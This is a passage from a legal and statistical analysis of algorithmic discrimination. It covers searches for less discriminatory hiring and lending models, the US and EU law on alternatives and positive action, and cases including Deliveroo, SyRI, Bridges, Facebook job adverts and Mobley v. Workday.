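Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that developers and deployers should have to search for alternatives before they use a model. An employer can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one that harms fewer people. Developers already compare many versions to find the most accurate, so also comparing pass rates by group would add little work.

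Black and colleagues believe that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy almost always exists. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a model must be before this stops being true. Suppose another employer has 6,000 male and 4,000 female applicants, and 30% of the men and 25% of the women would do the job well. A perfect model would pass only those people, leaving a gap of 5 percentage points between the pass rates of men and women. Passing 200 unsuitable women as well would close the gap. Those 200 are fewer than 3% of the 7,200 unsuitable applicants. Only a model that makes fewer than 200 mistakes is certain to have a gap.

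No real hiring model is nearly that accurate, so an employer cannot defend a gap just by saying that men and women differ on average. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows which applicants are suitable. A developer has only their applications and may be unable to train the model that exists in theory.

### Searching with a limit or a penalty

Before a search, the employer chooses a measure of performance and decides how much of it to give up for a smaller gap. It then trains many versions of the model, varying the features, the settings or the sample of past applications. It discards the versions that perform too badly and keeps the one with the smallest gap. As a formula:

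Choose the model with the smallest G, provided that S ≥ S₀ − ε

G is the men's pass rate minus the women's, S is the share of those passed who perform well, S₀ is S for the original model, and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the employer keeps the original model. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point it chooses the retrained model, and with 4 points the neutralised one.

An employer can instead set a penalty, λ, for each point of the gap:

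Choose the model with the lowest (100 − S) + λ × G, with S and G in percentage points

If λ is 1, the original model scores 35 + 9 = 44, the retrained model 36 + 4 = 40 and the neutralised model 39 + 2.5 = 41.5. The retrained model has the lowest score whenever λ is between 0.2 and 2. The original is best only if the employer would not give up even a fifth of a point of performance to narrow the gap by one point.

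For simple models, a computer may be able to find the least discriminatory version. Laufer and colleagues report that Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) did this for linear models, which add up weighted features. In general, finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, but finding one that comes close is much easier. A court could therefore reasonably expect a large improvement where one is available, but not the least discriminatory model possible.

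American lenders have searched for less discriminatory alternatives for years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this search. Most of those who described a method removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. This is unlikely to help with learned proxies, because the remaining features can usually replace the missing one. A few lenders trained thousands of versions and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Others refused to give up any performance.

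### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained each type of model 100 times on random samples of the data, chose the version with the smallest gap, and checked it on records they had not used before. The table compares that version with the average of all 100. The performance score is the share of suitable people who pass minus a weighted share of unsuitable people who pass.

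| Dataset and type of model | Change in the gap | Change in the performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 points | No significant change |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Adult, random forest | −1.0 point | +0.012 |
| German Credit, all three types | No significant change | No significant change |

The search helped on one dataset, and in one case it also improved performance. The German Credit dataset is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with.

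A search for less discriminatory alternatives to a commercial model ended in a dispute over how much performance a company must give up. Upstart, the lender that employs Sharma, agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables were close proxies for protected groups, but it found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a lower rate. The firm treated this disparity as a reason to look for alternatives, not as a violation in itself. Such a search can start from a disparity in results, so nobody has to identify a proxy first.

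The monitor tried different combinations of the model's inputs and different training settings. In September 2022, it found an alternative that it thought would probably have been viable, but Relman Colfax explains that Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to its newer models.

The monitor counted an alternative model as comparable if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's. Upstart rejected this approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy" of its models. Upstart offered an alternative of its own, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement.

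The monitor's approach usefully prevents a company from rejecting an alternative because of a difference too small to measure, but the range depends on the amount of data. If the invented employer had followed 300 hires, the 95% range around its 65% would run from about 60% to 70%, and both alternatives would count as comparable. With 3,000 hires, the range would run from 63.3% to 66.7%, and only the retrained model would count as comparable.

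### How an improvement can vanish

A search can also find an improvement that isn't real. Suppose the expert trains 100 versions that all have a true gap of 9 points, and tests each on a separate sample of 600 men and 400 women. Chance would typically move each measured gap by about 2.8 points. The best of the 100 would appear to have a gap of only about 2 points, but its gap among new applicants would still be about 9. The expert should therefore choose a version using one set of records and measure its gap on another.

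This creates a problem in court, where both sides may already have examined all the data. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone could write a rule that passes only the good performers in an old dataset, giving it perfect accuracy there, and everyone in a new dataset, leaving no gap there. No employer could use such a rule. They would accept an alternative only if a court can reasonably expect that, on future applicants, it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap. A complex model that the claimants fitted to the employer's records would deserve more suspicion than a slightly altered version of the employer's own model.

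The claimants may also have data that the employer lacked when it chose its model. Two versions might have looked equally good in development, and only the later results for the 10,000 applicants might have shown that one rejected more women. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the employer's past conduct on the data it had at the time. To decide which model the employer should use from now on, the court can find the later results useful too.

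### When a search is good enough

An employer can always train one more model, so it needs a reason to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that it stop once the expected improvement from another model is worth less than the cost of training it. The employer cannot know that improvement exactly, but it can calculate an upper limit. After t versions, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is at most:

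1 − [(t − 1) ÷ 0.05 + 1]^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

Multiplying this by the smallest gap so far gives an upper limit on the expected improvement, since no model can narrow a gap by more than its full size. The table is based on an assumed gap of 4 points for the best version. With 2,640 places, narrowing the gap by one point lets 24 more women through.

| Versions trained | Chance of a better one, at most | Expected improvement, at most | Additional women, at most |
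|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11.3% | 0.45 points | 11 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.30 points | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.04 points | 1 |

In experiments with public data on income, employment and mortgages, Hays and colleagues found that the true improvement shrank even faster. After about 60 versions, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. They trained about 4 million models for roughly $165 of computing, so cost would be a weak reason to stop after five. However, commercial models use far more data, cost more to train and may vary less from one version to the next.

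The calculation covers only the kind of retraining that the employer has tried. The invented employer could train a million versions of its model on its managers' past invitations and prove that another would hardly narrow the gap, but all of them would have learned from decisions that favoured men. A version trained to predict how well people do the job might have a much smaller gap, and a court should ask whether the employer tried one.

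### Which alternative would count

In the United States, the result depends on how closely an alternative must match the original, and the law on this is unclear. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor wrote that an alternative must be equally effective, taking its costs into account, but she did not have a majority on this point. The Supreme Court adopted that standard in *Wards Cove*, and Congress then told courts to apply the law as it stood the day before that decision. Black and colleagues conclude that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost something. Some lower courts still require an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective".

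Neither alternative counts if "equally effective" means at least 65%, but if it allows a difference of 1 or 2 points, only the retrained model counts. The employer's own practice could help a court decide how large a difference to allow. One person whom Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed asked why lenders that let an ageing model lose 2.5% or 5% of its performance before retraining it would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. Similarly, if the hypothetical employer lets its success rate fall to 63% before it acts, it would struggle to argue that 64% is unacceptable.

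Hays and colleagues recount that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has also changed its position on cost. In 2020 it said an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some increase in cost would not be enough to rule one out.

In Europe and the UK, the employer has to show that its model is necessary, so it matters how the employer's aim is defined. If the aim is to find capable staff, the retrained model achieves it almost as well, and a judge could find the original unnecessary. If the aim is the highest possible success rate, the employer could say that only the original achieves it. A judge should be wary of an aim defined so narrowly that only the employer's existing model could meet it. The neutralised model is a weaker argument for the women because its 61% is slightly below the 62% that recruiters achieved without any model,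 so it saves time but may not find better staff.

A judge who weighs the harm openly would compare the employer's loss under each alternative with the gain for women. Compared with the original, the retrained model gives the employer three fewer good performers in 300 hires and lets 120 more women reach the recruiter. Moving from the retrained model to the neutralised one would lose the employer nine more good performers and let through only 36 more women. The retrained model therefore looks like the best compromise, though a judge who gave great weight to the remaining gap could prefer the neutralised one.

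### Who has to find the alternative

Title VII requires the claimant to show a less discriminatory alternative, but Black and colleagues argue that the employer should have to prove, as part of its defence, that it reasonably searched for one. They find support in older cases. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative. The *Albemarle* court then said, but only in passing, that the complaining party had to prove an alternative. Even after Congress put the burden on claimants in 1991, an appeals court held in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) that the employer had to show other measures could not produce the same result.

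These cases give an American judge some basis for asking which alternatives the employer tried, though the wording of the statute favours an employer that tried none. There is a strong practical argument for changing this. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) notes that straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or a large part of its training data. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the monitor needed most of two years.

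The statistical test a court uses can also favour one side. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a test that assumes no less discriminatory alternative exists unless the data disprove it. If there are too few records, the assumption stands, so an employer should not be able to present that result as proof that it had no less discriminatory alternative.

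A duty to search would have to protect employers that search honestly. A rejected version can become evidence that the employer knew of a better model and refused to use it. But in the experiment with random forests on the Adult data, the version that looked best in development was the best of the 100 on new data only 30% to 37% of the time, so an employer that tests 100 versions will often reject one that later turns out to be fairer. If courts punished employers for that, it would be safer for them not to search.

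### Whether choosing a fairer model is itself discrimination

An employer that picks a model because more women pass is taking sex into account, and men who would have passed under the old model may object. The leading American case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates as a group scored higher than Black candidates. Because of this gap, the city discarded the results, promoted nobody and planned a different exam. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them because of race. An employer may discard results because of race only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

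The Court also said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to make the test fair to everyone. Choosing between models before using them fits this description better than cancelling a test does, because nobody has earned a result from the models yet. Many of the firefighters, by contrast, had spent months preparing and had already taken the examination when the city threw out the results.

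Black and colleagues argue that a developer who compares models by their effect on groups makes no decision about any individual because of race. They are less confident that training a model to equalise pass rates is lawful. Adjusting people's scores or setting a lower cut-off for women is riskier still, because Title VII expressly forbids employers to do either with employment tests.

The boundary between choosing a model and training one to reduce the gap isn't always clear. One lender lets its developers check a model's disparity during development without seeing anyone's race, but limits the number of checks. A lawyer there told Black, Bogen and colleagues that running 150 checks could be a "backhanded way" of getting the demographic information. Many lenders fear this kind of liability and so have avoided newer methods that would probably reduce disparities more.

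Banks and colleagues warn that courts may not accept even the choice of a different model. They imagine an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model's results, then retrains the model on reweighted data or adopts a less accurate one with a smaller gap. Under *Ricci*'s reasoning, a court could treat either step as racial discrimination. They acknowledge that *Ricci* could be read narrowly because the city acted after candidates had taken the examination, but they think the Supreme Court's recent decisions on race point towards a stricter rule. An alternative that predicts equally well should be easier to defend than the less accurate model in their example, since the employer can also point to its accuracy.

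In the invented case, the employer could adopt the retrained model for next year's applicants and argue that it has only designed a fairer test. But if it rescored this year's applicants, at least 120 men who had passed would lose their places, and they could rely on *Ricci*. The employer could reduce that risk by interviewing everyone who passes under either model, though this would give the recruiter more work.

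EU law allows some positive action, meaning measures that favour an under-represented group, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider whether reasons specific to the man outweighed it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred candidates of the under-represented sex even if they were less qualified.

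These limits would make it hard to justify adding points to every woman's score. They are less of a problem for the retrained model, which applies the same criteria to everyone and gives no woman a preference because of her sex. An employer that replaces an unnecessary criterion is complying with the ban on indirect discrimination, so it shouldn't need the exception for positive action. However, the three cases concerned preferences between individual candidates, so they do not settle whether an employer may train a model with a penalty for the gap between men and women.

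## What courts and equality bodies have decided about automated systems

Unlike the women in the invented case, real claimants have rarely argued every stage of an indirect discrimination claim. Courts have ruled against some automated systems because of rules that people wrote into them, and against others on separate grounds such as privacy. Most cases about learned proxies have been settled or are still going on.

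### Rules and characteristics that someone chose

In December 2020, a court in Bologna found that the food-delivery company Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against riders who went on strike. Deliveroo ranked riders by two scores. "Reliability" fell when a rider missed a booked session without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead, and "participation" depended on working the busiest weekend evenings. Riders with better scores could book the next week's sessions before everyone else. A rider who joined a strike at short notice therefore lost points just like one who simply didn't turn up. Italian law protects personal beliefs, and the court counted trade union activity among them.

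Deliveroo's ranking was a specified criterion because the company had decided which absences to count. The judge noticed that the program already made an exception when the platform malfunctioned, so Deliveroo could have made others. The company also failed to prove exactly how the program calculated the scores, so it had little to support a justification. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the unions that had sued and to publicise the ruling.

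In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi, which had refused a man credit for an online purchase of building materials although he had no record of missed payments. Its scoring system gave points for sex, first language, age and place of residence, based on how often people in each category defaulted. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination, prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000 if the lender continued. The tribunal did not need to identify a proxy, because sex was one of the inputs.

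The EEOC alleged that recruiting software used by the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The case, which Chien and colleagues list among their 15 enforcement actions, ended in a settlement. An age limit like this is easy to prove and remove once someone sees it.

### Systems that failed on other grounds

One of the best-known European judgments on automated systems contains no finding of indirect discrimination. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable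 enough to justify the intrusion.

The government refused to disclose SyRI's risk models, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It denied that the system was self-learning, but the judges could not check this, so it is uncertain whether people specified the system's criteria or the system learned them. The judges warned that the system might make biased connections with low income or an immigrant background. The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. Because the claimants won under privacy law, they did not need to show how the system's results differed by group, which they had no way to find out.

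In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on police use of a learned facial recognition system. The police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and had scanned crowds that included Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff. The court held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient.

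Bridges also relied on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*, which requires public authorities to consider how their actions affect protected groups. The police had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not reveal its training data. An officer reviewed every match before acting on it, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software. They made no finding that the software was biased. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but the force could use the technology again once it corrected the defects.

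The equality duty helps claimants because it requires the authority to investigate before anyone has proved a disadvantage. It doesn't apply to an ordinary private employer, so the women in the invented case could not use it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a face-recognition system to spot suspected shoplifters. Chien and colleagues report that the system once generated more than 900 alerts in five days for a single image. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. The case ended with a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of the technology. The Commission brought the case under consumer protection law, so it did not have to ask whether preventing theft justified the errors.

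### Facebook's delivery of job adverts

Two equality bodies have found indirect discrimination in a machine-learning system, the software that chooses which Facebook users see a job advert. The software bases its choice partly on predictions of who will respond. Campaigners tested it by placing adverts without targeting either sex. In one Dutch test, more than nine in ten of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist were women, while adverts for mechanics went overwhelmingly to men.

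The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had made an unlawful distinction by sex because the company had not disproved a presumption of discrimination. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights also found indirect discrimination and recommended that Meta stop it, but Meta disputed the decision. Neither body can impose its conclusions on a company, so a user who wanted a binding order or compensation would have to go to court.

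These decisions are the closest European examples to the invented case, but they don't establish that Facebook's model used a proxy. Many users tell Facebook their sex, so the software could have relied on that, on behaviour that reveals it, or on both. A court or equality body can find indirect discrimination from the unequal results alone, without knowing which of these the software used.

The US Department of Justice had already challenged the same kind of system over housing adverts, alleging that Meta's software used characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Under a settlement announced in June 2022, Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and to build a system that reduces the difference between the people eligible to see an advert and the people who see it. If women were 50% of the eligible users but 70% of the viewers, the system would have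 to narrow that 20-point gap.

This remedy suits a learned proxy better than an order to remove a feature. It sets a target for the results and lets Meta work out how to reach it, so deleting one feature is not enough if others produce the same disparity. Because data on race was missing, the settlement also allowed Meta to use a privacy-enhanced version of the method that estimates race from surnames and addresses. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether Meta's original system was unlawful.

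### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of suppliers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which supplied the hiring software, instead of the employers that had rejected him. He therefore had to show that American employment law covers such a supplier. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted his theory in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Workday could be liable as an agent. The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of their hiring to its tools. Lin rejected his separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

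On Mobley's account, Workday's software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but recommended some candidates and rejected others. On this reasoning, a developer faces more legal risk from a proxy the software learns than from a criterion the employer specifies. An employer who enters a diploma requirement for the program to apply has made the choice itself, whereas the developer is taking part in the decision if the program learns which applicants to prefer.

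Lin then allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. She had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they made his claims plausible. Workday objected that Mobley had not identified a specific practice because its tools varied between customers. Lin inferred a common component from his rejections for more than 100 jobs across many employers and industries. She compared them to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like Mobley.

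That comparison is generous because the 100 applications all came from one person with one career history, so the effect of Mobley's race cannot be separated from anything else in his file. The rejections may not even be very surprising. If each application had a 2% chance of success, about 13% of applicants would fail 100 times in a row, although with a 5% chance fewer than 1% would. Mobley also alleged that the training data was biased and that he received rejections in the middle of the night, and he cited research on other systems, such as Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which had disadvantaged women. Together, his allegations were enough to begin discovery, but he will need results from many applicants to prove his case.

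Lin also considered whether Workday's tools could infer Mobley's race and age from his résumé, which listed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college that admits only men, and the graduation year 1995. She found this plausible when analyzing his claims of intentional discrimination, but dismissed those claims because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended the result. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effects, but under the appeals court's case law, knowledge of a disadvantage does not prove intent. He may ask to restore the claims if discovery produces evidence. A plaintiff in Lin's court would therefore need more evidence than the warning itself to support Fagan's suggestion that keeping a close proxy after a warning can reveal intent.

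### One policy across many employers

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. The court found that he had substantially alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. It reasoned that the question of whether the system disadvantages older people would have the same answer for every applicant in the group, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight and the applicants had different qualifications. The injury they alleged was having to compete on unequal terms.

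Workday replied that it made no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The company's website had also advertised "job recommendations". Workday said its software could not reject anyone without the employer's participation, but Mobley's theory did not depend on automatic rejections.

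Much of the press coverage overstated the order's importance. Lin applied a standard close to the one for a motion to dismiss, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". The order's only direct consequence was a notice telling other applicants they could join. Lin did not find that Workday's tools treat older people worse, and she expressly allowed Workday to challenge the group again after discovery.

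The age claim also faces a legal risk unrelated to software. Appeals courts for other parts of the country have held that the federal age discrimination statute allows only existing employees to bring disparate impact claims, so an applicant there could lose with the same evidence. Lin disagreed with that reading in 2024 and again on 6 March 2026. According to HR Dive, Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to extend the statute to applicants, but Lin noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thought the March order changed little in the case. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question of whether applicants can bring these claims before the case ends.

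### The June 2026 ruling on proxies for disability

By 2026, three more named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and the case included claims of sex discrimination. One of the new plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, alleged discrimination because of physical disabilities. She described a learned proxy in her complaint, claiming that hiring tools can infer an applicant's health from medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery" and then screen the person out.

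Lin allowed this claim to continue on 22 June 2026. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, Workday argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add the new theory, and Lin found that an earlier order covered it. Workday had not disputed that the allegations were sufficient in law, so the ruling did not decide whether proxies of this kind are unlawful. An Asian American plaintiff's attempt to add a race claim failed because the plaintiff did not have permission.

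The more important part of the ruling concerns California law. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that the state's employment discrimination statute could cover that conduct even when the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. California's Supreme Court has held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the plaintiffs don't first have to prove that a Workday customer broke the law.

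Workday denies the allegations. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that is accurate, it doesn't answer the claim about proxies, because a model could learn to treat a qualification such as a Morehouse degree as a sign of race.

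### The missing evidence in Mobley

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the records they need. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused their request for Workday's bias tests. They had argued that Workday gave up its right to keep legal advice confidential when it publicised the testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". The judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not give up that right, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Under this ruling, a company can tell customers that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who sue it.

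The same order dealt with the applicants' records, which belong to Workday's customers. The judge found that Workday had no right to obtain the records on demand and could not be compelled to produce them. But some customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by referring the plaintiffs to Workday, and the judge encouraged the parties to agree on a solution. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire, but those reports cannot show which applicants passed the tools' screening at other companies.

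On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed class certification for the race, sex, age and disability claims and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

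If the data include graduation years, an analyst might be able to estimate ages from them, though with errors like those in estimates of race from surnames. Without some measure of age, the plaintiffs cannot show a disadvantage, even if their account of how the tools work is plausible.

Workday also argues that the case involves several practices. The challenged features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two companies built them on different training data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. This is a stronger objection than the one Lin rejected in 2024, because it concerns the tools themselves as well as the customers' settings. If the features are separate models, proof that one disadvantages Black applicants would not show that the others do.

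Another of Workday's arguments is less convincing. The company notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Suppose the invented employer licensed its model to other companies and only some of them used it. If men passed 30% of the time everywhere, and women passed 21% of the time with the model on and 29% with it off, a woman would be rejected 79% of the time at companies using the model and 71% at the others. Her own list of rejections would look much the same for both, and only pass rates by group could reveal that the model lowers women's pass rate by 8 percentage points.

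Lin has set a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. She has not yet ruled on whether the software causes a disadvantage or whether Workday could justify one.

### Insurance, tenant screening and credit

*Huskey v. State Farm* concerns the insurer's system for processing homeowners' claims. The plaintiffs allege that its algorithms predicted fraud more often for Black policyholders, whose claims then faced more scrutiny. In September 2023, a federal judge in Illinois allowed a disparate impact claim to proceed under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers the terms of housing and related services. Swisher reports that the judge dismissed claims under two other provisions but left the plaintiffs free to try again.

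A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true. Chien and colleagues therefore overstate the State Farm ruling when they write that the plaintiffs had "demonstrated a probable likelihood that their allegations have merit". The plaintiffs claimed to have found statistically significant racial disparities, but State Farm had not yet had to respond with evidence. The plaintiffs also ask in their complaint whether an equally valid method with less effect on Black policyholders exists, so the case could eventually test the law on alternatives.

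Rental applicants in Massachusetts had more success against SafeRent, though by settlement. SafeRent sold landlords a score based partly on credit history. The applicants alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people who paid with housing vouchers. Their strongest argument was that the score did not account for the vouchers. A voucher guarantees the landlord much of the rent, so a poor credit history is a weaker sign that the tenant will fail to pay it.

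SafeRent's alleged fault was mostly in the choice of inputs, which people had made, even if software determined how much each one counted. In 2024, the company agreed to pay $2.28 million and change how it screens applicants with vouchers. The insurer Allstate had reached a similar settlement years earlier, agreeing to a new pricing algorithm while denying that the old one discriminated. Both settlements changed systems that applicants could not have corrected themselves, but neither produced a ruling that others can rely on.

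New York's financial regulator examined lending data in detail after customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits. Its 2021 report found no unlawful discrimination. Investigators used regression, which compares applicants who are similar on chosen factors, and concluded that the lending policy and its statistical model would not produce a disparate impact. For each person who had complained, the bank could give reasons for its decision, such as income, debt or missed payments.

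The regulator had the kind of access that Mobley's lawyers lack, and its finding shows that a suspicious pattern of complaints may have an innocent explanation. The finding still depends on which factors the investigators controlled for, because controlling for a proxy can hide a disadvantage. Since they found no disparate impact, they did not need to decide whether the bank could have justified one.

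### Two lawsuits against employers

In *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in Michigan in August 2025, the plaintiff sued the company that used the hiring software. According to Swisher, the complaint alleges that Sirius XM screened applicants with tools, supplied by iCIMS, that relied on schools, employment history and zip codes. These factors correlate with race, and the tools allegedly excluded a disproportionate number of African American applicants.

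Suing the deployer should avoid some of Mobley's problems, because an employer is clearly covered by employment law and should be able to obtain its own applicants' records. But the complaint also relies on Section 1981, an 1866 civil rights statute. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim under that statute for lack of intent, and a list of correlated inputs would not be enough to show intent.

In the other case, which concerns dismissals, 26 current and former employees sued Meta in California on 13 July 2026 over its plan to lay off about 10% of its workforce, nearly 8,000 people. They claim that managers relied on lists from a "constellation" of internal AI systems, FindLaw reports. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Used AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions for Layoffs* (2026), the alleged factors included productivity and the number of AI tokens used, a measure of how much someone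 uses language models. The employees say this disadvantaged people who had missed work for medical reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the 26 had taken leave for caregiving or pregnancy, including eight women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who took parental leave.

Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions. Even if the employees are right about the factors, the problem may be a criterion that someone specified rather than a proxy that a model learned. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one employee alleges that her score for adopting AI fell because the system counted her leave as a gap. Suppose two employees each use 100 units a month when they are at work, and one takes four months off. Averaged over the whole year, their scores are 100 and 67. Averaged over the months they worked, both score 100. Someone has to choose which average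 to use, and the second would be an easy alternative to the first.

The public may never learn which account is right. Carlton Fields (2026), another law firm, points out that Meta's employees had signed arbitration agreements, so private arbitrators will decide each person's claim in confidence. If an arbitrator decides whether Meta's metrics were justified, the reasoning will not guide courts. The lawsuit only asks the court to block the dismissals in the meantime. Judge William Orrick refused emergency relief on 17 July, although he said the case raised "serious questions", and set a 24 August hearing on that request.

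### How far each case got

None of the rulings in the table decided, on full evidence, whether a learned proxy was justified. The Bologna court considered justification, but for a criterion that Deliveroo had specified. The Dutch and French equality bodies came closest, but their decisions do not bind Meta.

| Case | System and type of criterion | Legal basis and stage reached | Result and remedy |
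|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna, Deliveroo (2020) | Ranking of riders; specified | Indirect discrimination; justification failed | €50,000 to the unions and publication of the ruling |
| Finland, Svea Ekonomi (2018) | Credit scoring with sex and language as inputs; specified | Direct discrimination; final decision | Ban on the practice, backed by a conditional fine of €100,000 |
| Netherlands, SyRI (2020) | Fraud detection; undisclosed | Right to private life; final judgment | Legislation without binding effect |
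| England and Wales, *Bridges* (2020) | Face recognition; learned | Right to private life, data protection and public sector equality duty; appeal judgment | Declaration that the police acted unlawfully |
| Netherlands and France, Facebook job adverts (2025) | Advert delivery; learned | Indirect discrimination; non-binding decisions | Finding of unlawful distinction by sex; recommendations in France |
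| US, Meta housing adverts (2022) | Advert delivery; learned | Fair Housing Act; settled | $115,054 and a system to narrow gaps in delivery |
| US, Rite Aid | Face recognition; learned | Consumer protection; settled | Five-year ban on using the technology |
| US, iTutor | Age limits in recruiting software; specified | Employment discrimination; settled | Settlement |
| US, *Mobley v. Workday* | Scoring and ranking of applicants; allegedly learned | Disparate impact; discovery and disputes over group claims | No finding on discrimination; hearing in March 2027 |
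| US, *Huskey v. State Farm* | Fraud prediction for insurance claims; allegedly learned | Disparate impact; one claim survived a motion to dismiss in 2023 | No finding on discrimination |
| US, SafeRent (2024) | Tenant scores; chosen inputs, with undisclosed weights | Disparate impact; settled | $2.28 million and changes to screening |
| New York, Apple Card (2021) | Credit decisions; statistical model | Fair lending law; regulator's investigation | No unlawful discrimination found |
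| US, *Harper v. Sirius XM* | Screening of applicants; allegedly learned | Title VII and Section 1981; complaint filed in 2025 | Allegations only |
| US, employees v. Meta | Selection for layoffs; disputed | Leave, pregnancy and disability laws; merits go to arbitration | Emergency relief refused in July 2026 |

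## Who can enforce the law and what they can order

Suppose one of the rejected women wins her claim. If women had passed the hypothetical model's screening at the men's rate, 3,000 people would have competed for the 300 jobs, so she lost roughly a 10% chance of being hired. If the job would have paid her $30,000 more than she earned elsewhere, a court might value that chance at $3,000, and the employer could pay her that amount and keep using the model.

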